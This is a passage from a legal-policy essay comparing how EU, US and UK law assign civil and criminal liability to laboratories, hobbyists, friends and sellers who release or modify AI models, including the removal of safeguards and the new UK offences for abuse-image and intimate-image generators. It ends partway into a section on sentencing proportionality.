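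The seller charges for access, so he would lose the open-source exemption if he were the model's provider. He does not need the exemption because he is not the provider. He either used too little compute to modify the model or only hosts a version that someone else modified. The AI Act's rules on products built on models may still apply to him. In California, his revenue would matter only if he had also used 10^26 operations, and he would have to charge each of his 200 subscribers 2.5 million dollars a year to reach the 500 million dollar threshold.

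These rules impose duties only on the laboratory. Leaving out the hobbyist and the friend is defensible, since neither could do much after handing over the file, though the hobbyist could have tested his version before posting it. It is harder to justify leaving out the seller, because he alone can still monitor his users and cut them off.

### What compute and revenue miss

The main objection to these thresholds is that they measure the resources needed to build a capable model, while changing or copying one takes very few. Fine-tuning uses a small amount of training compute, but compressing or merging models may use none, so compute thresholds may miss the accounts that repackage uncensored models. Revenue thresholds also miss them because they generally give the files away.

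Lawmakers know about the gap. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. Such models could pose that risk fairly soon, because open-weight models closely follow the leading closed ones.

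American legislators have also tried to cover cheaper derivatives. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the amendment removed New York's distillation rule. Neither was aimed at people like the hobbyist. The distillation rule began at 5 million dollars of computing, about 17,000 times what he spent, and would have covered a well-funded company that copied a leading model's abilities into a smaller one.

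The case for using compute is mostly practical, because developers can estimate it fairly easily as a single number, usually before training is finished. Nobody can know the number of downloads in advance, and testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skill that most hobbyists lack. The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check" because so many developers have to work out whether the rules apply to them. It says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller developers could use fairly easily, and it may take benchmark results into account. SB 53 likewise requires California's technology department to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

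Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover the hobbyist would also cover a very large number of harmless people whose models hardly anyone downloads. Many of them would never hear of the duty, and a regulator would learn little from their transparency reports. This is a strong argument against applying the existing duties to everyone, but a weaker one against a narrower rule for particular acts, such as removing safeguards from a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, because far fewer people do that.

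The reviews required by the American laws are unlikely to extend those laws to small suppliers. California's technology department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The statute directs it to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier" and the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones. As leading developers use more computing, that instruction favours raising the 10^26 threshold, which would exempt older models that are still capable enough to be dangerous, along with their developers.

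## Who pays when a released or modified model causes harm?

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union should be able to claim compensation for injuries from defective software without proving carelessness. American victims mostly still have to prove it. Neither system has a general liability tier for small suppliers. In the EU, liability depends mainly on whether someone supplied the software commercially, so a seller with 200 subscribers is more exposed to claims than a hobbyist with 500,000 downloads. In the United States, one proposal would make the largest developers pay for catastrophes without proof of fault, while another would excuse them from liability.

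### Software becomes a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and keeps their principle of strict liability. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective.

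The legal definition of "product" now includes software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this covers software in the cloud as well as copies on a customer's computer, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Source code alone is not a product because it is only information. Model weights, like source code, do nothing until another program runs them, but nobody reads them for information, so courts will probably treat them as software or as a component of the system that runs them.

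Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. If an attacker disables a hospital's computers, the hospital has no claim, but a patient injured as a result might. The new rules remove the financial caps that the old ones allowed, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A small manufacturer therefore owes as much as a large one for the same injury.

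The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but a supplier that never tested its model will have little evidence for a rebuttal.

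When a criminal misuses a defective model, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the criminal afterwards. But the victim must prove that the model was defective, which is harder in these cases because the manufacturer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose tool to be useless to criminals. The victim's best answer is that leading developers now routinely train models to refuse obviously dangerous requests, so the public is entitled to expect such refusals.

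### When giving software away is a defence

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply without engaging in commercial activity. Supply can be commercial even when nobody pays, so free release alone does not qualify for the exemption. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is probably acting commercially, while a university research group that publishes them probably is not.

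The Directive does not define "commercial activity", which will lead to disputes over borderline cases. Germany's draft law treats software as commercial if the supplier offers it in exchange for personal data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026). A hobbyist who requires an email address to download a model could therefore lose the exemption. It is less clear whether a hobbyist would lose it by accepting a few dollars in tips, or by taking paid commissions while posting models for free.

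The Directive's exemption does not pass to later suppliers. Legal 500 notes that a manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product may still be liable for it. The first business to sell something based on a volunteer's work may therefore owe all the compensation, while the volunteer owes nothing under the Directive.

The Directive leaves national liability for carelessness in place, so an exempt supplier can still be liable under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules but withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Someone injured by a hobbyist's model therefore has to rely on ordinary national law, which usually means proving fault.

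### Modifiers, distributors and small software firms

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer for liability purposes. The Commission's guideline of one third of the original training compute does not apply to liability, so courts will probably use the Directive's own test. Under that test, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

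Removing a model's safeguards clearly increases the risk. But developers of open-weight models know that people do this, and a careful developer will mention it in the risk assessment. The change then counts as foreseen, so whoever made it does not become the manufacturer. If a careless developer leaves it out, responsibility may move to the modifier. Read literally, the test therefore favors developers who assess risk poorly. Courts may avoid this result by considering what a competent assessment would have included.

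The concept of "control" is just as hard to apply to open-weight models. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Open licences permit modification in general terms, so a victim could argue that the laboratory consented to the hobbyist's change and remains responsible. The laboratory would reply that a general permission is not consent to the removal of its safeguards.

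A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). During that time, the manufacturer cannot escape liability for a lack of necessary safety updates by showing that the defect arose after release. If publishing corrected weights counts as supplying an update, even though nobody has to install them, open-weight developers may stay responsible for their models long after release, which many of them do not expect.

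A modifier who becomes the manufacturer has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a repaired washing machine, but fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so it may be impossible to identify an unaffected part.

Businesses that pass on a product unchanged are distributors. If the victim cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or similar party established in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor is liable only if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces where consumers can make contracts with traders. It probably doesn't cover a site where most people download free files from individuals.

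When several parties are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The Directive's only concession to small firms limits claims among the liable parties after one of them has paid. Suppose a robot company pays someone its robot injured because of a small firm's defective software. The robot company cannot recover the money from the software firm if it waived that right in their contract and the firm was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The victim can still sue the small firm for the full amount, and a robot company with more bargaining power can refuse to sign the waiver.

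### The new rules will probably start late in some countries

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and a victim generally needs that national law to sue a private company. In June, only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten other states had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany's bill was still in parliament when Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* described it, but was due to take effect on time. Matheson wrote on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

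National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, with a few exceptions. For example, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a state can remove this defence for particular categories of product if it justifies doing so. This exception could matter for AI because developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it, so they would often rely on the defence.

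The 1985 rules continue to apply to anything already on the market when the new rules take effect. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules, but a substantially modified version released in January 2027 may come under the new ones, as Jones Day points out. Whoever modified the model could face stricter rules than the company that trained it.

Britain may follow. Its Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. It expects to report in late 2027, and any change in the law would come later.

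### American law and open release

US product liability covers only sales and other commercial distribution, so it may not apply to many open-weight releases. Ramakrishnan (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, vol. 43) imagines a developer that publishes a model's weights without adequately testing whether the model encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads the model, and it induces him to hurt himself. Product liability arguably applies if the developer gave the model away for commercial advantage, for instance to increase demand for something else it sells, but almost certainly does not if it had no commercial motive.

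This limit would remain even if more courts agreed that AI models are products, as a federal judge in Florida did in 2025 in a case about Character Technologies' chatbot. Negligence claims have no such limit, so the teenager could bring one either way.

It is less certain how far negligence law covers crimes by third parties. The general duty of care extends to the risk of helping a criminal, but judges make exceptions when liability would burden ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences. But Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida decision that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

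Published weights resemble both cases. Like cars, they have mostly lawful uses. But the developer makes them available to everyone, including people it would never knowingly supply, and the worst possible harm is much worse than a car accident. A court is therefore more likely to find a duty if the model gives substantial help with mass-casualty weapons than if it writes persuasive emails.

Ramakrishnan also considers a case in which a developer lets a university fine-tune its model to diagnose rare diseases, the university does so carelessly, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He thinks the university may be liable but the developer should not be, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. That exception could decide many open-weight cases. The developer of a popular open-weight model does not know who will misuse it, but the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face are good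 evidence that somebody will remove its safeguards.

The victim must then prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. If the victim claims that the laboratory did too little to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, the laboratory can answer that the hobbyist would have removed stronger training too. The victim would do better to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless, but then the court has to weigh all the benefits of the release. Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation when the carelessness is clear and made exactly that kind of accident more likely. That could help with an obviously reckless release, but probably not with a borderline one.

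Negligence law offers little remedy for some common harms from modified models. It imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so women depicted in deepfakes will often need another basis for suing.

### Proposals to extend or remove developers' liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The bills differ sharply in how they treat small suppliers.

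The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The harm would have to involve at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, a billion dollars of property damage in a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could be liable only if it used more than 10^26 operations in training and develops, maintains or controls a model capable of such harm.

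Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model, or anything derived from it, for five years after release. That protects victims of a modified copy, but the bill's general clause has no five-year limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. The bill does not settle whether the open-weight clause replaces the general one. If it does, developers who publish weights would be better off than those who keep them private, because their liability would end sooner.

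The ARCH Act exempts everyone who is not such a developer, including hosts, resellers and downstream modifiers, provided they are not affiliated with one. The exemption applies only to the Act's own strict liability, so victims could still sue an exempt hobbyist for negligence or under any other existing law.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would declare capable general-purpose models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. It counts anyone as a developer who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, however little compute they used. The ARCH Act requires both. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* defines a frontier model as a versatile one that could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm if it ran without meaningful human control.

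Read literally, this bill would make the hobbyist a frontier developer, because he maintains a version of a capable model. The friend would be a "deployer", a term that includes anyone who makes such a model available to others. Each could owe the whole loss if the model was defective and their own acts were a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough for the law to recognise. The drafters may not have intended this, since their stated concern was large developers that push liability onto smaller companies.

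Their test of substantial alteration also differs from the EU's. The original developer escapes liability only if a third party changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen and that change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and neither does any modification the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer must prove that the exception applies. Because safeguards are so often removed, an open-weight developer could almost never use it. Leaving a known danger out of a risk assessment would not help the developer, so this test avoids the EU's perverse incentive.

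Illinois's SB 3444 would have reduced developers' liability instead. According to WIRED's reporting, quoted in Crooks and Liars' *OpenAI Wants IL Bill That Would Exempt Them From Most Damages* (2026), the bill would shield a developer from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage, provided the developer published safety, security and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield would apply only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. OpenAI supported the bill.

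SB 3444 was still a proposal in April 2026. In July, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which leaves duties under other laws in place. OpenAI also supported SB 315, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026).

SB 3444 would create a tier that favours the largest suppliers. At the hobbyist's price of 300 dollars for 10^20 operations, the laboratory's training run cost about 300 million dollars, so the laboratory would qualify for the liability shield, while a start-up that spent 20 million would not. The argument for the shield is that no company can insure against a billion-dollar catastrophe, and that a clear rule gives developers a reason to publish their safety practices. But publishing a report is much easier than acting carefully, and the bill would excuse ordinary carelessness in the cases where it does the most damage.

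### Should responsibility follow release, control or misuse?

The ARCH Act places most of the responsibility on whoever releases the model. Deciding whether to publish the weights is the last chance to prevent all later misuse at once, and the developer makes that decision knowing that others will remove the safeguards. As Ramakrishnan points out, publishing the weights also gives away capabilities that malicious fine-tuning could bring out. The developer can test for these capabilities beforehand by removing the safeguards from its own copy.

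Ramakrishnan nevertheless opposes strict liability, even if it applied only to dangerous capabilities. He cites the benefits that a developer cannot charge for and the likely spread of dangerous capabilities. Once many models can find software flaws, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not account for that. This is a good objection to treating every release alike. It is weaker against strict liability for the first developer to publish weights with a new and dangerous ability, because attackers could not have obtained that ability elsewhere.

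Others would place responsibility on whoever has control. The party that can test a model, watch its users and withdraw access can often prevent harm with little effort, and it should pay if it fails to. The university in Ramakrishnan's example would then be liable for its own fine-tuning, and the seller for harm caused by subscribers he could have cut off. But a developer could reduce its liability by giving up control. A company that hosts its model would have to keep monitoring and repairing it, and could avoid that duty by publishing the model instead. The Directive partly deals with this by making the moment when a product leaves the manufacturer's control relevant to whether it was defective. A developer can therefore be liable for publishing an unsafe model even though it can do nothing afterwards.

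The third view is that only the person who misuses a model should be responsible. AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan's example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack supports this up to a point, since hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for the novice's thefts. But he calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. As the anthrax case shows, people who hold something exceptionally dangerous have a duty to consider who might get hold of it.

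If a stranger modifies a published model and it causes harm, a court applying current American law could find that the original developer was careless to publish it. Critics of open release objected in 2023 that if the law blames only the modifier, the only person liable may be someone nobody can identify. That would be much closer to the truth under SB 3444 than it is now. If a laboratory had published its reports and was merely careless, the victims of a catastrophe could sue only the modifier and any other suppliers the bill doesn't protect. Even if they found the modifier, he would probably have too little money to compensate them.

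The three views are compatible, since a victim can sue several people and a court can divide the loss among them. The disagreement matters most when one of those people cannot be found or has no money, because someone else then has to cover that share.

### The four suppliers

Suppose the laboratory publishes its model after 9 December 2026 and the hobbyist removes the safeguards. The friend's acquaintance uses the file to write a program that wipes family photographs from 1,000 home computers in the EU. Each owner spends 400 euros trying to recover the photographs, for a total of 400,000 euros.

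Under the Directive, the laboratory is the only one of the four the owners can realistically pursue. They would have to show that it released the model commercially and that the model was defective, perhaps because its safeguards were too easy to remove. The laboratory would argue that the hobbyist's change caused the defect. The hobbyist is exempt if he supplied the model non-commercially, and the friend is not a distributor because he was not in business. If the claim against the laboratory fails, the owners bear the 400,000 euro loss unless they can prove fault under national law.

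The seller was not involved in this attack, but he would be more exposed than the hobbyist if one of his subscribers had used his service to carry it out. He counts as the manufacturer if he substantially modified the model or sells it under his own name. If he only passes it on, he has to name a responsible party within a month, and naming the hobbyist probably would not help because the hobbyist's software is exempt. The owners would still have to prove a defect, but if they did, he could owe the full 400,000 euros, equal to 2,000 euros per subscriber.

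The ARCH Act would not apply to the photographs, because the loss is too small. Suppose instead that the program disables insulin pumps and kills 120 people in a state that has adopted the Act, and that the laboratory's training run used slightly more than 10^26 operations. The Act would not cover the laboratory if the run had used exactly 10^26.

| Supplier | Directive: wiped photographs | ARCH Act: 120 deaths |
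|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Liable if it released the model commercially and the model was defective at release | Strictly liable if the deaths were reasonably foreseeable and occurred within five years of release |
| Hobbyist | Exempt if his supply was non-commercial | Exempt |
| Friend | Not covered | Exempt |
| Seller, if his subscriber was the attacker | Liable as manufacturer or distributor if the model was defective | Exempt |

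The laboratory would pay for the 120 deaths even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Nobody would be liable under the Act if there were 99 deaths and no other qualifying harm, or if the laboratory had used half as much compute, although the families' losses would be the same in the latter case. The families would then have to sue for negligence, and could potentially sue the laboratory, the hobbyist or the seller, depending on whose version the attacker used.

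The friend could be a defendant too. American negligence law can apply to someone who carelessly entrusts a dangerous thing to another person, and Ramakrishnan expects this rule to cover dangerous models that are not defective. If the friend knew that his acquaintance had talked about hurting people, he would have a weaker defence than the hobbyist, who knew nothing about the 500,000 people who downloaded his file. But the families would have to find the friend, and he probably couldn't pay for even one of the deaths.

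## When is supplying an AI model a crime?

Under the laws covered so far, a supplier can lose money but cannot go to prison. Britain went further in April 2026, when Parliament created two criminal offences, one for AI tools that generate child sexual abuse images and one for tools that generate fake intimate images of adults. Both apply whether a person gives one copy to a friend or a company supplies thousands of customers, and the sentencing judge decides whether to treat those cases differently. The EU has prohibited many of the same tools since 2 December 2026, but enforces the ban with fines.

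### The British offence for child abuse image generators

British law already made it illegal to make, possess or distribute AI-generated child abuse images, but not to distribute a model designed to produce them. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to other offenders for large profits. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 in 2024.

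Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child abuse images or helping to create them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers a file of weights, a small adapter file and a website that runs the model for customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine, or both.

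The section covers only things made or adapted *for use* in creating abuse images, so its definition includes a purpose even though it does not use a word such as "intentionally". A general image model does not qualify merely because somebody could misuse it. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. People who make or adapt one do not have this defence, presumably because they know what they designed it for.

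The hard cases will involve models that somebody adapted for another reason. Suppose a hobbyist retrains an image model on legal pornography and removes its filters, and the new version will also produce abuse images. A prosecutor could argue that he adapted it to facilitate making them. The hobbyist would answer that he adapted it for a legal purpose, and this argument should usually succeed, since the section concerns what a thing is for, not everything it can do. But he can't be sure until the courts have interpreted the section.

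There are also defences for people who investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Anyone who receives a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. Ministers can authorise organisations to possess generators for testing. Without authorisation, a company could commit the offence by checking how easily someone could turn its model into a generator. The factsheet mentions only "relevant organisations", so an independent researcher may find permission harder to get.

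Sites such as Hugging Face have their own exemption. A host does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Someone who copies a file for a friend must prove both that they did not know what it was and that they had no reason to be suspicious. The larger distributor has the easier test, which is the reverse of a rule that demands more from larger suppliers. The easier test is reasonable for a site with two million models, which cannot examine each one closely.

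The Act contains no exemption for AI developers, although according to the factsheet the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Developers of ordinary models do not commit the offence because they did not build them to make abuse images. A company that built a model for that purpose would be as guilty as anyone else, and so would any of its directors who consented to or connived at the offence. Since 29 June 2026, British companies of any size can also be criminally liable for offences that their senior managers commit within the scope of their authority, according to Mondaq's *Crime And Policing Act 2026*.

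The offence does not depend on the number of copies, the number of recipients or the money earned. The judge can consider these factors when choosing a sentence, in line with the principle that punishment should match the seriousness of the crime. A sentence of at least 12 months also makes the offender subject to the rules for registered sex offenders, so a very minor supplier might avoid registration.

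The closest thing to a heavier tier is a separate offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which has a maximum sentence of ten years. It applies to anyone who runs, maintains or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. The higher maximum depends on the person's role and intention, so it covers a moderator with that intention on a forum of twenty members, but not someone who carelessly hosts a site with a million.

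The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers make regulations. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's note for police forces, says that only some provisions started on 29 June. In late August, the official text still listed both the offence for child abuse image generators and the ten-year offence as not in force, though ministers may have started them since. Someone who supplied a generator before the start date cannot be guilty of the new offence for that supply, but anyone who still has the file on that date could be guilty of possessing it.

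### A wider test for fake intimate images

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use in generating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Possessing such a thing is not an offence, so people who only download a "nudification" tool do not commit this crime.

The main difference is that the prosecution does not need to prove what the defendant intended or knew. It is enough that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for this use. The defendant has a defence if he can prove that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make images without the subject's consent.

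The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), describes these as strict liability offences, meaning here that the prosecution need not prove a guilty mind. It argues that they are fair because the prosecution must still prove the supply and its apparent purpose beyond reasonable doubt. It adds that the defendant knows best what precautions he took, and that the offences would be much harder to prosecute if prosecutors had to prove a lack of precautions.

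This offence could apply to some of the accounts that posted celebrity models on Civitai. A model that reproduces a real woman's face is not necessarily for making intimate images, but the circumstances that can show its purpose include the description, the sample pictures and the site where the uploader posted it. An uploader who avoided the word "nude" to get past the site's rules could still be convicted if the rest of the page made the purpose clear.

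The defence is more useful to suppliers who host a model than to those who publish its weights, since publishers can only take precautions before release, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data. A court might decide that a publisher who did this took every reasonable step, or that publishing the weights was itself unreasonable. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) announced guidance for police on the offence in October, but that guidance is non-statutory and the courts will have to settle the question.

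### The EU bans systems and leaves most hobbyists out

In July 2026, the EU added prohibitions to the AI Act covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU gave companies until 2 December to comply.

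The EU ban reaches further than the British offence for child abuse images in one respect, because a provider can break it without intending to build a tool for making the prohibited material. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the ban applies to providers when producing this material is the system's purpose, and in some cases when it is a reasonably foreseeable result. Providers need adequate technical safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* summary. A company that sells a general image generator with weak filters could therefore break the EU ban without committing the British offence. The ban also covers deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, if they make the prohibited material with it.

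It is less clear whether the ban covers individuals who publish models. An individual can be a provider under the AI Act, even if they give the system away for free. But the Act treats something as placed on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. The ban also concerns AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when other components, such as a user interface, are added. A hobbyist who posts weights is therefore probably outside the ban on both grounds. A company that publishes an image model to promote its business can argue only that weights are not a system, and that argument fails if it also offers a website for trying the model.

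The fines do vary with company size. Under the AI Act, the maximum for a prohibited practice is the higher of 35 million euros and 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could owe up to 700 million, and one with a turnover of 1 million could owe up to 70,000. Both maximums are 7 per cent of turnover, so the small company's is proportionally no lighter.

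### Making release itself a crime

The British offences would do little about a model that helps people build weapons or break into computers, because its supplier may have had an innocent purpose. A legislature could instead make it a crime to publish or hand over the weights of any model with a specified dangerous ability, whatever the supplier intended.

The main argument for an offence of supply regardless of purpose is that release is irreversible, and an attacker can use a model published by a well-meaning researcher as easily as one published by an accomplice. The offence might also deter hobbyists who could not pay damages. Prosecutors would not need to prove a purpose, which is difficult when a supplier says he removed a model's refusals because he found them annoying.

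But the offence would treat very different people alike. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model to take medical notes and shared it with a colleague would commit the same crime as someone who posted the model on a terrorist forum. Many hobbyists could not tell whether the law covered their file, since the original developer may not have published the model's test results. Police could not pursue everyone who passed on a copy, and the people they chose to pursue might not be the most dangerous. The ban would also take models away from defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used open-weight models to investigate the July attack.

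Another serious objection is that a criminal ban on publishing weights would restrict freedom of expression. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, protects the freedom to receive and impart information. States may restrict this freedom for purposes such as preventing crime, but only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Weights are, in the words of the British Act, information in electronic form, and researchers publish them so that others can check and build on their work. A ban would stop all of this to prevent misuse by a minority.

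The strength of the free-speech objection depends on whether model weights are more like a book or a machine. People don't read weights to learn an author's opinions, and the danger comes from what weights do when a computer runs them. This justifies regulating them more than books. It does not remove the objection, because a model's output is mostly text and pictures, and a law aimed at dangerous abilities may prohibit a model for what it can explain. American courts would face a similar question under the First Amendment.

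The free-expression objection has little force against the narrow British offences. A model trained to produce images of child abuse has almost no value as research or opinion, and the image offences already limit expression in the same way. British law also punishes possession of written guides to abusing children, and the 2026 Act extends that offence to guides to generating the images. But the government's human rights memorandum examines the offence for fake intimate images under the rights to a fair trial and to property, without discussing freedom of expression. That offence is more likely than the child abuse one to catch a borderline publisher, because it depends on how a reasonable person would see the model.

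### The four suppliers

The table applies the British offence covering child abuse image generators, assuming it is in force, and a hypothetical offence of publishing or handing over the weights of a dangerous model. In the first column, the hobbyist has adapted the laboratory's model to make abuse images, and the friend and the seller supply his version. In the other two columns, he has only removed the model's general refusals.

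| Supplier | British offence: adapted to make abuse images | British offence: general refusals removed | Broad offence: any transfer of dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | No offence | No offence | Commits it by publishing |
| Hobbyist | Commits it by adapting and supplying | Probably no offence | Commits it by publishing |
| Friend | Commits it unless he proves he had no knowledge or cause for suspicion | Probably no offence | Commits it by copying the file for one person |
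| Seller | Commits it by supplying a service, with the same defence as the friend | Probably no offence | No offence, because subscribers never receive the weights |

If a model makes abuse images, a hobbyist whose copy is downloaded 500,000 times and someone who gives it to one friend face the same maximum sentence of five years. This is tolerable because the person who gives it to a friend is guilty only if he knew or had reason to suspect what he was handing over, and the judge can give him a much shorter sentence. The number of offenders could still be very large, because everyone in Britain who downloads the hobbyist's model possesses a generator, and those who knew or suspected what it was have committed the offence too.

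Under the broad offence, the seller would be the only one of the four to escape liability, even though he is the only one who charges for the model. The legislature could close this gap by covering access as well as weights, but it would also criminalise every company that sells access to a comparably capable closed model, unless it exempted companies with adequate safeguards.

The friend would be a criminal under the broad offence even if his acquaintance only wanted help translating family letters. A legislature could avoid this by requiring proof that the supplier knew of a serious risk that the recipient would use the model to hurt people. The friend would then be guilty if his acquaintance had talked about an attack. The laboratory could also be guilty if it knew that some of its anonymous downloaders were likely to use the model to hurt people. The legislature would therefore have to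 decide whether knowing about one dangerous person is worse than knowing that a very large group must include a few.

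## What do proportionality and parity require of punishment?

Britain's new offence for child abuse image generators has the same five-year maximum whether a supplier reaches one friend or 500,000 strangers. The judge must therefore decide how much their sentences should differ. Judges in many countries rely on proportionality, which requires a punishment to match the seriousness of the offence, and parity, which requires similar sentences for similar offenders who commit similar offences. These principles support heavier punishment for large suppliers only if reaching more people makes the offence more serious. I think that depends largely on how many people the supplier could have expected to reach.

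### Punishment as blame

In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the legal scholar Andrew von Hirsch explains proportionality by comparing a fine with a tax. Both take money, but a fine also expresses disapproval of what the person did, and a heavier punishment expresses more disapproval. So if a court punishes one of two equally bad acts more severely, it unfairly treats that offender as more to blame.

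When two people commit equally serious offences, von Hirsch objects to giving one a longer sentence for seeming likelier to reoffend, even if doing so prevents some crime. His objection would also apply to a judge who gave a hobbyist an exceptionally long sentence to deter other hobbyists. He doubts that such departures achieve much. Crime rates respond little to small changes in punishment, and large changes are the most unfair.

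In sentencing, a punishment is proportionate if it fits what the offender did. In human rights law, a court deciding whether a ban on publishing weights restricts free expression too much would instead compare the burden of the ban with its aims. A ban could therefore fail the human rights test even if every sentence imposed under it were short.

Many critics of this theory reject the idea of basing punishment on what offenders deserve. Brooks (2025) acknowledges von Hirsch's influence on his own work but criticises von Hirsch's understanding of blame. Someone who cared only about preventing harm might want heavier sentences for large suppliers because deterring a large supplier prevents more copies than deterring a small one.

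### Ranking offences and setting the scale

Von Hirsch distinguishes ordinal proportionality, which concerns how punishments compare with one another, from cardinal proportionality, which concerns how severe they are overall.

Ordinal proportionality has three parts. Parity requires similar punishments for equally serious offences. Rank-ordering requires heavier punishments for more serious ones. Spacing requires the gaps between punishments to reflect the gaps in seriousness. Suppose a judge gave one year in prison for carelessly publishing a dangerous model, two years for doing so recklessly, and two years and a month for deliberately giving it to a terrorist. The ranking would be right, but the last gap would be far too small.

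Cardinal proportionality rules out absurd punishments that ranking alone would allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Retributive Justice* points out that a scale of fines from $1 to $100 could rank every crime correctly and still punish murder with a $100 fine. A scale that started at 40 years in prison could also rank crimes correctly, but it would imprison people for decades for littering.

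Von Hirsch accepts that proportionality does not give an exact sentence. Nobody can work out from first principles whether an armed robber deserves two years or three, because that depends on how a country punishes other crimes. Once a country has set its scale, equally blameworthy robbers should get similar sentences. He also argues for moderate scales, because a legal system with harsher penalties relies more on fear and less on people's sense of right and wrong.

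### What makes an offence serious

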